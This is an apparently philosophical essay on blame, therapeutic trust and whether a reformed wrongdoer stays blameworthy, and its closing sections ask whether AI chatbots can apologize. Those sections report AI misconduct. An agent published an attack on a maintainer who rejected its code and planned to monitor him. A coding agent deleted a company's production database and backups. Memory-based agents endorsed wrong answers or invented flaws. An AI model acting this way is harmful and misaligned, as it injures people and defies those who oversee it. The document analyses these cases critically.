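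The second effect matters more for the knowing treasurer. She already had enough reasons to leave the £600 alone, and one more might make little difference because she loses sight of them when she is short of money. If another officer told her he was counting on her and asked her to ring him when money was tight, she might learn to pause where she previously went wrong.

Therapeutic trust requires grounds for thinking that the person can respond to trust, though not for predicting that she will. Parents who gave a five-year-old the car keys could not justify it by saying they hoped to make him a good driver. How much being trusted changes the conduct of someone who can respond to it is an empirical question, which experimenters have tested.

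### Whether therapeutic trust is only a strategy

The daughter might find out why her parents lent her the car and feel that they had been managing her. Their hope of improving her is a practical reason, and according to *Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance*, practical reasons can support reliance but not trust. Her parents may therefore only be behaving as if they trusted her. Holroyd has a related objection to older theories that justified praise and blame by their good effects. She finds these theories coldly manipulative because they bypass the capacities that moral communication ought to engage.

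Whether the parents trust her depends on what else they think and feel. If they have put a tracker in the car and would react to a speeding alert as they would to a faulty thermostat, they are relying on the tracker and treating her as a device to adjust. If they believe that she owes them careful driving and would feel betrayed if she drove badly, they trust her by Holton's definition. They do not trust her in Faulkner's predictive sense, which requires them to believe that she will drive carefully. Therapeutic trust therefore counts as real trust on some definitions but not others, though it need not be a pretence on any of them.

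Manipulation usually stops working when the other person sees how it is done, so openness offers a practical check. The parents could tell her, "We aren't sure about this, but we think you can manage it, and we're counting on you," and this might work even better because it is honest. McGeer makes a similar point about telling someone that they could have done otherwise, which both reports an ability and encourages the person to develop it. Some of what people call trust is still only strategy. A manager who praises an employee's judgment to get unpaid overtime out of him isn't helping him become trustworthy.

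### Who bears the risk

A theory that recommends trusting people before they have proved themselves seems to recommend experimenting on third parties, often the same people who suffered the first time. The parents decide to lend the car, but a cyclist may be hurt if they are wrong. Club members who vote to give the treasurer her bank card back might be admirably generous, but other people will miss a competition if she takes the money again.

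A defender of therapeutic trust can reply that people ordinarily learn skills where mistakes do little harm. Beginners at mountaineering, one of Ryle's examples, start on easier climbs. The parents can ride along for a month before letting their daughter drive alone, and the club can give the treasurer £50 for refreshments before it gives her the main account. Baier said that trust concerns particular things, so the members can extend it in one matter and withhold it in others. They can also ask the people who would bear the loss, or agree beforehand to replace any grant that goes missing, so that the junior member doesn't lose the money.

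These precautions have a drawback. The less the treasurer could do with what she has been given, the less she practises the skill she needs to develop. Managing £50 perfectly, for example, is poor practice for managing £5,000. But where a failure would be grave and irreparable, the benefit to the wrongdoer can't justify the danger. No one should leave a child with a babysitter who has hit children, in the hope that the trust will improve him. The scaffolding view is consistent with this judgment but doesn't imply it. The view explains how trust might help someone change, but we need a separate account of fairness to potential victims to decide when anyone may try it.

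Blame can also burden victims, if they have to teach the person who hurt them. But someone else can sometimes do the teaching, as a scene from a Louis Theroux television documentary suggests. Brandenburg (2019), in *Inadequate Agency and Appropriate Anger*, describes how Earl, a man with severe brain damage, bursts in and verbally abuses his mother until she cries. Theroux guesses that Earl has just lost a video game, and tells him he should apologize. Earl says she doesn't care and asks why he should. Theroux looks pointedly at his mother, who is still crying. Earl looks too, then goes over, apologizes and hugs her.

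Brandenburg thinks Earl probably can't be expected to notice his mother's distress unaided in such circumstances, and so doesn't deserve blame. She still considers Theroux's reproach appropriate because it enabled Earl to respond to his mother's distress at the time, but she doubts that it would leave him able to do so by himself. Reproach can therefore prompt a wrongdoer to respond well on one occasion without teaching them to do so unprompted, and people judging the wrongdoer's progress would need to know whether it had done both.

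### Whether approval teaches people to understand

Brandenburg admits that Earl might not have been touched by his mother's distress at all. Perhaps he wanted Theroux to like him. The same doubt arises about trust. In *Normative trust as an equivalence relation*, Mark Alfano summarizes work by McGeer, Pettit and himself on how trusting people can lead them to become trustworthy "or at least simulate" trustworthiness. The difference matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to give the treasurer the bank card.

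Gogoshin (2023) develops this doubt into an objection in *A Challenge for the Scaffolding View of Responsibility*. McGeer says that responsibility requires sensitivity to moral reasons, and that susceptibility to other people's reactive attitudes is enough for it. But a person with that susceptibility may do the right things for the wrong reasons. Gogoshin grants that McGeer's answer is sophisticated and respects both the social nature of moral knowledge and the fragility of moral motivation. She thinks it fails because it redefines sensitivity to moral reasons to suit our practices of praise and blame, and overlooks our fragile capacity for genuine sensitivity. She would rather admit a gap between that sensitivity and what these practices require of people.

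Gogoshin's dissertation, *From Moral Influence to Moral Autonomy*, describes someone who responds readily to blame, apologizes and changes her behaviour without considering what made the blame fitting. The entitled treasurer might learn that members make a fuss when officers borrow money, and never borrow again, without seeing that the money was not hers. The dissertation adds that doing right sometimes means acting against other people's approval, as when they blame someone for acting well. A treasurer who depended on the members' approval might pay a popular captain's false expenses claim because everyone would be cross with her if she refused. In an earlier paper, Gogoshin argues that our practices require only sensitivity to approval and disapproval, which she thinks some robots could have too.

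McGeer's best reply starts with the point that blame can tell a wrongdoer what was wrong with her act. The junior member tells the treasurer that the grant was his and that he missed the competition, which directs her attention to what was wrong with taking it. If he only scowled, he might teach her to avoid scowls. McGeer also expects people to dispute blame they think is mistaken. Someone who only wanted approval would have little reason to do this once she saw what the members wanted to hear. And a mixed motive at the start doesn't rule out understanding later. Many children first share their toys to please a parent, then keep sharing when no parent is around.

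Ryle's contrast between habit and skill suggests a way to tell the difference. If the treasurer has only learned the habit of not borrowing cash, she may still take the club's van at weekends. If she has become more skilled at seeing what she owes the members, she should notice that taking the van raises the same issue before anyone complains. Cases where the members haven't said what they want, or want the wrong thing, would show the difference most clearly.

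This reply shows how blame and trust could lead to moral understanding, but not that they usually do. Gogoshin's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that responding well to blame is the same as responding to moral reasons. It is less effective against the claim that people seldom learn to respond to moral reasons without other people's blame, praise and trust.

### When other people make someone worse

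If people learn what matters from those around them, they can also learn the wrong things from them. Jefferson and colleagues examine cases of this in American street gangs and online communities of incels. Incels, short for "involuntarily celibate", are mostly young men, and they often reinforce one another's misogyny.

Gangs use many of the methods that other groups use to instil loyalty. They have meetings, ranks, rules, symbols and penalties, and new members may have to take a beating to join. Members treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all, and expect one another to retaliate. A gang may permit violence against rivals but condemn it against a fellow member unless its leaders have approved it. A young man in such a gang regularly receives approval, blame and trust, which make him more responsive to his fellow members' interests and less responsive to everyone else's.

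Incel communities also combine support with hostility. In one survey that Jefferson and colleagues cite, about 70 per cent of incels said their community gave them a sense of belonging, and about 75 per cent said they felt understood there. But the community also turns its members' loneliness into anger at women, and calls women "femoids", a word that makes it easier to ignore what they feel. Jefferson and colleagues think gangs usually damage their members' responsiveness to moral reasons more than incel communities do. A gang can take over a member's work, friendships and safety, and leaving may be dangerous. Most incels spend only part of their time in incel forums, often under false names, and hear other views at work or at home.

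These cases support McGeer's psychological claim because they show how strongly an audience can shape what people notice and care about. But they are a problem for her justification of blame and trust, which assumes that the feedback makes people better. Jefferson and colleagues assume that moral reasons are objective, so a gang can be wrong about them. Without some assumption like this, a recruit who has learned to attack rivals on command would count as a moral success by his gang's values.

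McGeer can say that responding to moral reasons includes challenging norms one finds objectionable. But a gang member whose friends all share a norm may never think to challenge it. Holroyd suggests that a person's audience might include people he could imagine but is unlikely to meet, such as groups who criticize what everyone around him takes for granted. This would help a little, but a gang member who can already imagine such critics well needs less help, and one who can't probably has to meet some.

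A more promising reply is that gang members often keep part of the skill. A man who attacks strangers may still treat his brothers and sisters well, and he already thinks that hurting a fellow member needs justifying. He has to learn to apply to outsiders a principle he already applies to his friends. Jefferson and colleagues think this is unlikely while he stays where he is, and compare him with people recovering from addiction, who normally have to avoid the places where they used drugs. They note that many gang members who live long enough leave the gang, as marriage and children come to matter more to them.

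Jefferson and colleagues add that some gang members may be less responsible for what they do, because their surroundings made it much harder to do right. They seldom think this of incels, who have more access to other views. Both groups would probably meet McGeer's modest requirement for being responsible agents, since they could still respond to other people's demands. But she separates being a responsible agent from being blameworthy for a particular act, so she could agree that some gang members deserve less blame.

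The treasurer's surroundings matter in the same way. If three of her predecessors borrowed openly, she learned to do it from them, and they now sit on the committee that will supervise her, their trust may only confirm to her that a treasurer may borrow if she is discreet. She would do better with a supervisor who has never believed this and who will ask about the van as well as the bank account.

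## The dispute over whether a reformed person is still to blame

If the treasurer gets such a supervisor, and ten years later everyone in the club agrees that she is as honest as they are, can they still blame her for the £600? In *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, Matheson (2024) examines this question with a case he calls Redeemed Wrongdoer. A young woman steals something, knowing that it is wrong, though she could easily have resisted. Later she apologizes, compensates her victim and feels guilty, and she changes so much that theft is no longer an option for her. Her victim forgives her, reconciles with her and correctly judges that she is trustworthy again.

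Matheson stipulates that she has changed and that her victim knows it, though a real club would have to find out whether she had changed. He thinks she is now less to blame for the theft than on the day she committed it. Randolph Clarke, in *Still Guilty* (2022), defends the opposite view, that someone who is blameworthy for an act always remains blameworthy for it.

Matheson and Clarke agree that a blameworthy person is a fitting target of blame, and that blame is fitting when it is accurate about her. They also agree that it will always be true that the woman was blameworthy when she stole, and that people may now have good reason to stop blaming her. Clarke even sees "a meanness of spirit" in undiminished blame of someone who has done so much to put things right. But he thinks that a person who still blames her may be ungenerous without being mistaken. Matheson thinks that person is mistaken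 about her, and compares blame with fear. It is fitting to fear a bear with sharp claws, even if the bear would notice our fear and we would do better not to feel it. If the bear loses its claws and teeth, fear is no longer fitting.

Matheson has less to prove, because a single case in which blameworthiness decreased slightly would refute the claim that it can never decrease. He argues only about minor wrongs and leaves open whether someone could ever stop being blameworthy for an atrocity.

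### Whether being the same person is enough

One reason to think that blame lasts is that the person who did wrong still exists. *Is Blameworthiness Forever?* (Khoury and Matheson, 2018) illustrates the appeal of this idea with a case of twins. Barry robs a liquor store and kills the owner, then convinces the detectives that his brother Larry did it. Larry doesn't deserve the blame he gets, because he isn't the man who did it. One might conclude that Barry will deserve full blame for as long as he is the same person.

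Khoury and Matheson reply that a person can remain the same person while losing everything distinctive about his mind. On one leading theory of personal identity, he remains the same person as long as the same living organism survives, whatever happens to his thoughts. On the other, he has to be psychologically continuous with his earlier self, but a chain of overlapping links is enough. At three you remembered much of what you did at two, at four you remembered being three, and so on. This chain makes you the same person as that two-year-old, although you may now share none of the child's memories, wishes or plans. Identity is also all or nothing, unlike change in a person, which comes in degrees.

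Khoury and Matheson test the idea that being the same person is enough to remain blameworthy with the case of Leon, a ruthless conquistador. At 30, he massacres the people of an island where the well water seems to give people very long lives. He drinks from the well and lives for another five hundred years, changing gradually as everyone does. At 530 he has the character of a saint. None of the attitudes that led to the massacre remain, and he has no memory of it. He is the same man under both theories of identity. Khoury and Matheson think he is no longer blameworthy, because to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him, and Leon no longer has the flaw.

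Khoury and Matheson propose that how blameworthy someone is for an old act depends on how much of the relevant psychology survives. A man who hasn't changed in the relevant ways is as blameworthy as ever, even after fifty years. Someone who changes gradually becomes less blameworthy gradually, though a moral epiphany could cause a sudden drop. Good works count only as evidence of a change, so a murderer can't become less blameworthy just by doing a little charity work. They leave open which attitudes matter and how much each one counts.

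The answer to this last question greatly affects how long the entitled treasurer stays blameworthy. If the relevant attitude was her belief that officers may borrow, she could stop being blameworthy as soon as she gave it up, even before repaying any of the money. If it was a deeper conviction that hard work earns her exemptions, she might be nearly as blameworthy after giving up the belief about borrowing as she was before. Khoury and Matheson could add that she still owes the club its money either way, since they allow that even Leon may have a duty to compensate his victims.

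Clarke replies that Leon still has a "pretty big flaw", that of having committed mass murder. Khoury and Matheson's conclusion requires the stronger claim that blame attributes to people the bad attitudes they have now, and Clarke thinks they haven't supported it. He also points out that, on their view, if a pill could change people's attitudes, a criminal could escape responsibility for one kind of crime by taking a pill that gave him a taste for another.

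A pill that made someone better would still be troubling. If one cured the treasurer of her weakness overnight, the members would have an excellent reason to give her back the bank card, but the junior member could agree and still feel that the treasurer had got off too lightly. Redeemed Wrongdoer avoids this problem because she has also felt guilty, apologized and paid. Her case is therefore stronger support than Leon's for the view that blame can end.

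### Clarke's case for lasting blame

Clarke's main argument starts from the claim that a person who commits an offence is guilty of it from then on. Serving a sentence or receiving a pardon may leave her owing nothing, but it doesn't make her innocent. Anyone guilty of an offence is culpable for it, and therefore to blame for it, and therefore worthy of blame. So she is permanently worthy of blame. Matheson objected that this confuses becoming blameworthy with remaining so. In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?* (2025), Clarke answers that Matheson left out the first step, that guilt lasts. "I was guilty of that offence, but now I am not guilty of it" sounds wrong, he says, because it can't be true.

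He seems to be right about the sentence. But guilt in this sense is a fact about the past, and his opponents can accept it while denying that a guilty person must still be worthy of blame now. Fazeli (2026) does this in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*. He holds that nobody can become innocent of what she did, but that what she later does and undergoes can change what she deserves for it.

Clarke also has a good reply to Matheson's comparison with dancing. Matheson points out that it would be silly to go on calling a dancer good after she has become a bad one. Clarke answers that when we admire a dancer we are usually assessing the person, who can change, but when we blame someone we are responding to a particular act, which can't. Praise for particular acts does seem to last. We can praise Harriet Tubman for her good deeds forever, and nobody thinks she has already had all the praise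 she earned.

Clarke also argues from forgiveness. We can forgive only someone who is to blame, so if reform and amends had already ended the treasurer's blameworthiness, the junior member would have nothing left to forgive just when he had the best reason to forgive her. Matheson suggests that the act of forgiving may itself end her blameworthiness. Clarke objects that this would give victims an extraordinary power over other people's attitudes, since the junior member's forgiveness would also make the secretary's indignation a mistake.

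Clarke accepts that resentment can reasonably fade, but he denies that this shows that blameworthiness fades. He uses an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch, in which ten-year-old Megan's ball rolls harmlessly into a neighbour's flowerbed and the neighbour berates her until she cries. At forty, she would be unreasonable to resent him as she did then, even if he had never apologized. But he has done nothing in those thirty years to become less blameworthy. Her resentment has run its course, just as grief can fade even though the loss is still as great.

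### What is left to hold against her

Matheson's best challenge to Clarke is to ask what blaming Redeemed Wrongdoer could consist in. They agree that to blame someone is to hold something against her, and that this takes more than noting a blemish on her record. Matheson argues that the milder ways of holding something against her don't fit. Nobody can hold her to her obligations, because she has met them. Disappointment no longer fits, since she has given people reason to place their hopes in her again. Distrust doesn't fit either, because she is trustworthy and has shown it. He doubts that indignation could be accurate if these milder attitudes are not. He adds that blame stings, and that it would hardly sting her to hear that she did wrong but has since put it right, which is the sort of thing people say to comfort someone.

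Clarke calls this challenge forceful and answers it by imagining someone who has not yet taken the theft up with the treasurer, such as a club member who has been abroad. He knows everything she has done since, but he still means to tell her what he thinks of the theft, and to tell other interested people who haven't heard. Until he gets satisfaction, he won't carry on as if it had never happened. Clarke thinks this attitude could be fitting for him even if it would no longer be fitting for the boy who forgave her. Since there could always be another such person, Clarke concludes that she is always worthy of blame, though she can be redeemed without settling matters with every one of them.

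Fazeli replies to Clarke that a latecomer's indignation may be reasonable only because he doesn't know the whole story, but Clarke's latecomer does know it. It seems better to ask what would satisfy him. If he is content when the treasurer says, "Yes, I took it, and I was wrong," then he wanted an acknowledgement, which she probably owes to anyone with a stake in the club. If nothing she could say would content him, his attitude seems much less fitting. Clarke has therefore made a good case that people can always expect her to admit the theft. Whether that expectation amounts to blame is a smaller question, partly about how to use the word.

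### What might bring blame to an end

Those who think blame can end disagree about what ends it. Khoury and Matheson think it is reform, while Andreas Carlsson, according to Fazeli, thinks it is feeling guilty. On Carlsson's view, being blameworthy means deserving to feel guilty, and a wrongdoer who has felt all the guilt she deserves is no longer blameworthy. This view handles the pill case well, because someone who took the pill to escape blame would still deserve to feel guilty.

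Hannah Tierney thinks that reform and guilt are not enough to end a person's blameworthiness. In her example, again reported by Fazeli, Jackie looks after her friend Edie's houseplants, never reads the instructions and kills the plants by overwatering them. By the time Edie comes home, Jackie has felt exactly as guilty as she deserves to and has become an attentive person. Edie blames her anyway, and it would be bizarre for Jackie to object. Tierney holds that Jackie remains blameworthy until she has discharged her duties of repair, for example by apologizing and offering to replace the plants. On this view, someone whose victim has died can never fully discharge these duties and so remains somewhat blameworthy. Tierney calls this unfortunate but accepts it.

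Critics of all three views point out that we still blame Hitler, who now has no character to reform, can't feel guilt and can't repair anything. Clarke takes this as strong evidence that blameworthiness doesn't depend on any of these things. Matheson answers that we blame the dead as they were when they were alive. Fazeli objects that if past flaws are enough to make blaming the dead fitting, they should also be enough for reformed people who are still living. Carlsson suggests that the dead are blameworthy to the extent that they deserved guilt when they died, but Fazeli replies that nobody can now deserve guilt he can no longer feel. Fazeli also objects to Tierney's account of blame as a demand for repair, because nobody can demand anything of the dead.

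Fazeli proposes that a wrongdoer is blameworthy for as long as she deserves harm, meaning harm that people inflict on her because she deserves it. On this view, if a friend steals Fazeli's fountain pen at a seminar and Fazeli later reproaches him in front of everyone until he feels thoroughly guilty, the friend has received the harm he deserved and is no longer to blame. Fazeli also counts damage to a person's interests as harm, and he thinks those interests can continue after death. Clarke concedes that such a view can escape his objection about the dead if people can suffer harms they never feel.

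The proposal looks weaker in the treasurer's case. Suppose the members shun her for a year, and this is as much harm as she deserves for taking the £600. On Fazeli's account, she is then no longer to blame for taking it, even if she has repaid nothing and thinks she did nothing wrong. He could reply that refusing to repay is a new wrong, for which she is to blame. But Tierney would say that the old wrong is still unsettled, and the boy who missed his competition would probably agree.

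### What follows for trust

Dead wrongdoers matter a good deal in choosing between these theories, but nobody has to decide whether to trust them. For a living wrongdoer, the questions of blame and trust are easier to separate than the dispute might suggest. Clarke doesn't contest Matheson's claim that it would be unfitting to distrust Redeemed Wrongdoer. He defends a readiness to speak up about the theft, which doesn't require doubting what she will do next. So a member who accepts his view can't offer the treasurer's lasting blameworthiness as a reason for keeping the bank card from her, since on Clarke's account she would be just as blameworthy whether or not she had reformed.

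The end of blame also doesn't show that someone deserves trust. Carlsson accepts that a person can stop being blameworthy while keeping the flaw that led to the wrong, as long as he has felt guilty enough. The knowing treasurer could have felt as much guilt as she should and still lose sight of her reasons whenever she is short of money.

In practice blame and distrust are hard to separate, partly because withholding trust can be a way of blaming. Matheson discusses T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means changing one's relationship with her, which might involve trusting her less without feeling any anger. An observer may therefore not be able to tell whether a member who opposes the treasurer's return expects another theft or still blames her for the last one. One way to find out is to ask what evidence would change his mind, because if no evidence about her could, he isn't really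 worried about the money. Matheson allows that a victim's refusal to trust again is often understandable even when it no longer fits the facts, and this applies more to the junior member than to the rest of the committee.

Lasting blame can also damage trust indirectly. Clarke's latecomer intends to tell people about the theft. If he tells new members about the £600 but not the ten years since, they will distrust a trustworthy person. He can avoid this by mentioning both.

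Blame and trust are most closely linked when people doubt that the wrongdoer has reformed. Khoury and Matheson mention a friend who has betrayed us before and claims to have changed, and an old man living quietly in Canada who turns out to have been a Nazi guard. They think we feel ambivalent about such people partly because we can't tell how far they have changed. On their view, members who are unsure whether the treasurer has changed should be unsure both how blameworthy she still is and whether to trust her, and the same evidence would help with both. Clarke would say that the members should be unsure only whether to trust her. But he thinks real remorse can give us reason to stop blaming someone, partly because it gives us hope that she will do better, and he warns that people can fake it. So anyone who agrees with him would also want to know whether the treasurer's remorse is real.

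The treasurer may still feel guilty after everyone else has stopped blaming her. Matheson thinks a redeemed wrongdoer who feels just as guilty as before is making a mistake, because when she remembers the theft she confuses her past self with her present one. But he finds the mistake admirable, since such memories can strengthen her reform. If the knowing treasurer still feels guilty about the £600 the next time her car breaks down, she may be harder on herself than she deserves, but she is probably also less likely to steal from the club again.

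## The view that machines cannot make amends

The treasurer's guilt is useful because she connects it with something she did and means never to do again. An AI chatbot could write a well-worded letter of apology for the treasurer in seconds, and another for its own mistakes just as quickly. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, argue that the chatbot's apology for its own mistakes would not be genuine. They mean chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever a user types.

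In one of Magnus and colleagues' examples, from October 2024, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot's reply expressed sorrow and sympathy, promised to help make things right, and asked what the question had been about. Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to a bank's recorded apology to callers for the delay. The chatbot's reply is tailored to the situation, but it still falls far short of Smith's categorical apology. Smith's list describes an ideal, so falling short of it doesn't by itself show that chatbots can't apologize at all. Magnus and colleagues therefore look for a stronger argument.

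### What an apology requires

Magnus and colleagues agree with Helmreich that an apology, like an umpire's call of "out", is an act and not just a report. A spectator who shouts the same word puts nobody out, because he doesn't have the umpire's position. Similarly, a chatbot might have true beliefs about its mistake, and even state them, but lack the agency and social standing to apologize for it.

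An apology also needs first-person attitudes, because the treasurer has to think that *she* took the money. Magnus and colleagues doubt that chatbots can have such thoughts. When you hear somebody say "I am angry", you conclude that the speaker is angry, not that you are. A chatbot produces sentences with "I" because it learned from texts full of them, and repeating other people's first-person language doesn't give anyone first-person beliefs.

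This argument is a little hasty, since children also learn the word "I" from other people. The important question is whether a system can use the word to keep track of itself, and some evidence suggests that current systems do this badly. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments in which agents received a persona in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model. When the prompt stopped stating the persona, the agents went back to calling themselves Claude, the name of the underlying model, even with fifteen turns of earlier conversation to draw on. A system whose use of "I" depends so heavily on its instructions is poorly placed to take the blame for what it did under earlier ones.

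Finally, a person who accepts an apology assumes that the other party can answer for what they did and commit to changing. Hieronymi's account requires a change of heart that the person can ratify. If chatbots have no beliefs or intentions, as Magnus and colleagues hold, they have no change of heart for a user to ratify.

### Why make-believe does not help

The philosopher Fintan Mallory suggests that treating a chatbot's statements as assertions is a useful kind of make-believe. Magnus and colleagues accept this for the sake of argument, but deny that such make-believe works for apologies.

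Their reason comes from a distinction that Mallory takes from Kendall Walton, between pretense that interests people for what they imagine and pretense that helps them talk about something real. A child who pretends that the couch is a fire engine cares about the imaginary fire engine, and could use a bathtub instead. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there cares about the real sky, and neither of them has to believe that Orion is a giant hunter.

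Asking a chatbot when a museum opens is like using Orion's belt. We pretend that the chatbot is telling us something, and if its output is reliable, we learn when the museum opens. But if it gets the day wrong, then produces an apology, and we pretend that it is sorry, we are only imagining remorse, as the child imagines a fire engine. We learn nothing more about the museum or anything else outside the chatbot.

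Magnus and colleagues concede that better chatbots might make the pretence useful. If a chatbot apologized more profusely for worse mistakes, and didn't apologize when it had made none, users could tell from its apologies how serious a mistake was. Such apologies could help a user decide what to check, but they would do little for someone who wanted the chatbot to acknowledge a wrong.

### What newer agents can do

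Part of the argument depends on what chatbots were like in 2023 and 2024. Many kept nothing from a conversation after it ended, so they could hardly make plans or sustain a relationship. They also tended to apologize whenever a user complained, even if the complaint was baseless.

Memory has improved since then. AI agents use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, and *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that agents in current frameworks write their own lasting notes. An agent can therefore carry a lesson into later sessions, but it often applies the lesson too widely. In one example, a user who had failed an exam asked for kindness. The agent saved this as a rule about empathy and later endorsed an incorrect solution. When the notes came from users hurt by uncritical feedback, agents invented flaws in sound arguments. These agents made the opposite error to a treasurer who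 learns from her mistake only not to borrow cash, which is too narrow a lesson.

An agent may also make a promise to do better that its setup gives it no way to keep. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an old idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what was promised. If an agent says that it will remember a correction but saves nothing, its promise is empty from the start. The knowing treasurer, by contrast, will still be there to keep her promise, though she may break it the next time her car needs repairing.

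Chatbots still produce apologies on request. In January 2026, a user asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to apologize for generating intimate images of minors, and it produced an apology, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026).

Even if developers fixed all these problems, the rest of the argument would still apply to any system without attitudes. Its notes might prevent it from repeating a mistake, much as a second signature protects the club's money, but it still wouldn't care about the mistake. Magnus and colleagues expect that chatbots may one day identify the principle they violated and credibly signal that they will avoid similar errors, but doubt that a chatbot could share a commitment to that principle.

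This part of the argument depends on the premise that these systems have no attitudes. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) cite several philosophers and researchers who argue that language models form something like beliefs, desires and intentions. Magnus and colleagues know of such arguments and are unconvinced. If the premise is wrong, they can still say that a belief about a mistake is not yet remorse for it, but they cannot rule out a change of heart so easily.

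### An agent that attacked a programmer and apologized

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to the library's code. He rejected it because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him as a gatekeeper. Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), another post on the agent's blog, lists plans to monitor Shambaugh's response and "build a case for AI contributor rights".

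The agent later published an apology. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh traces the attack and the apology to one 59-hour stretch of activity, with the attack eight hours in. He thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20 per cent chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

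The apology seems to have changed very little. Shambaugh notes that the attack stayed online afterwards, although an agent that could publish posts could presumably have taken one down. Anyone could therefore still read the claim that, in Hieronymi's view, an apology withdraws. This mattered because about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its blog.

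The agent went on proposing code to other projects, and Shambaugh reports no further attacks. The operator, who came forward anonymously, said they had told the agent to "act more professional" after it reported complaints. We can't tell whether the agent's later conduct reflected anything it had learned from the incident or only this instruction, and a few days of good behaviour would be weak evidence of reform anyway. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why. Shambaugh asked them to shut it down, and the agent's account on the code-sharing site GitHub then became inactive.

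In one comment, the agent argued that an operator can't correct it as a boss corrects an employee, because it can only work within the parameters it was given. This was wrong, because the operator could have switched it off, taken away its ability to publish or rewritten its instructions.

The same affair also led to a human apology. The news site Ars Technica covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site admitted this, and the reporter apologized and took responsibility. Shambaugh still wanted a fuller correction, but he said readers knew who to be unhappy with and could press the site to earn back their trust.

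Other agents have produced more detailed admissions. In April 2026, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, posting as lifeof_jer, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that when asked to explain itself, the agent listed the specific safety rules it had violated. This comes closer than Copilot's reply to naming the faults and the principles, as Smith requires. The list couldn't bring back the data, though Crane said the data had been restored by the time *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reported on the case.

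### Which part of the system could reform

Suppose MJ Rathbun had behaved better for years after its apology. To call this reform, we would need to say what had changed.

The wrongdoer might have been whatever takes part in a single conversation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and repeats its calculation for each one. The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that too little connects these steps for anything to persist through them, and that the lasting partner we seem to be talking to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model carries forward far more information from earlier tokens than the transcript contains. In one model much smaller than the leading ones, the step at token 101 draws on 64,000 separate streams of such information. If they are right, something may last long enough to take in a correction and respond to it. But the correction has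 no effect on the next conversation if nobody saves it.

The agent's stored memory lasts longer. A file called SOUL.md described MJ Rathbun's personality in plain English. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." According to the file, the agent persisted through its files and could update them. If the agent had replaced "Don't stand down" with a rule about respecting maintainers' decisions, anyone with access could have checked the change, whereas the club can't inspect its treasurer's character directly. But the operator could have restored the old line just as easily. Self-editing can also make an agent worse, and Shambaugh suspects that it contributed to the combative version of the file.

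Changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, would go deeper. Retraining can alter how a model tends to behave in every conversation, including those with people who never complained. MJ Rathbun's operator, however, switched between models from several companies, so one model may have written the attack and another the apology. The philosopher David Chalmers would count a conversation as one continuing individual if each model took over the context from the last. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to say that a new model means a new individual. On their view, a second model would be apologizing for what another individual did, which it knew about only from the record.

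The developer might also replace the model with a successor. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that an agent can keep its individual history when its underlying model changes, though the new model may use the same memories differently. If a successor has no record of the wrong and behaves better, users are safer, but it is hard to say that anything has reformed.

For most practical purposes, we can focus on the part of the system that explains the harm. If MJ Rathbun attacked Shambaugh because of its personality file, the urgent task was to change that file. If the same model would have done so under almost any instructions, its developer had to change the model. Neither change would settle who should make amends to Shambaugh.

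### Repair as a duty of people and institutions

People and institutions can make the commitments that an agent may be unable to keep. In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder (2025) use Walker's account of moral repair to argue that people and institutions owe more than a technical fix when an algorithm harms someone. They criticize AI ethics and regulation for concentrating on preventing harm and largely neglecting what should happen afterwards.

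Their main example is the 2020 controversy over exam grades, named after Ofqual, England's exam regulator. An algorithm lowered the grades of many students, including students in Bangladesh who took British exams, before the exam boards withdrew its results. The students welcomed their better grades but still felt a deep sense of injustice. Some had blamed their teachers, who had no say in the system. Many of these students later apologized, but the teachers continued to resent the boards for using them "as human shields".

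The boards had stopped using the algorithm and reversed its decisions, which are two of the three usual remedies, the other being compensation. Wong and Rieder argue that victims can receive all three without an acknowledgement that someone wronged them. They want developers, deployers and those who authorized a system to accept responsibility, apologize, and give assurances that the harm will not recur. They also want the wider community to reaffirm the standard that the system violated, in this case fairness in grading.

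It can be hard to identify the person responsible when many people and machines contribute to a harm. The AI Incident Database entry on MJ Rathbun lists an unknown deployer, the OpenClaw software that ran the agent, an unknown language model, and Moltbook, a social network for agents. Wong and Rieder propose that when individual responsibility is unclear or insufficient, the community should take over the work of repair.

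Communal repair gives victims some protection, but it could reward people for keeping their part unclear. MJ Rathbun's operator knew who had deployed the agent but didn't give a name. Other programmers could support Shambaugh and correct the record, but they couldn't promise on the operator's behalf to supervise the next agent properly. Shambaugh therefore wants rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, and that make operators liable. Communal repair seems best as a supplement to such rules.

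Operators may owe something even if they didn't intend the harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we expect him to feel regret and perhaps to approach the family. MJ Rathbun's operator had less excuse than the driver, because the operator had told the agent to answer comments without asking first.

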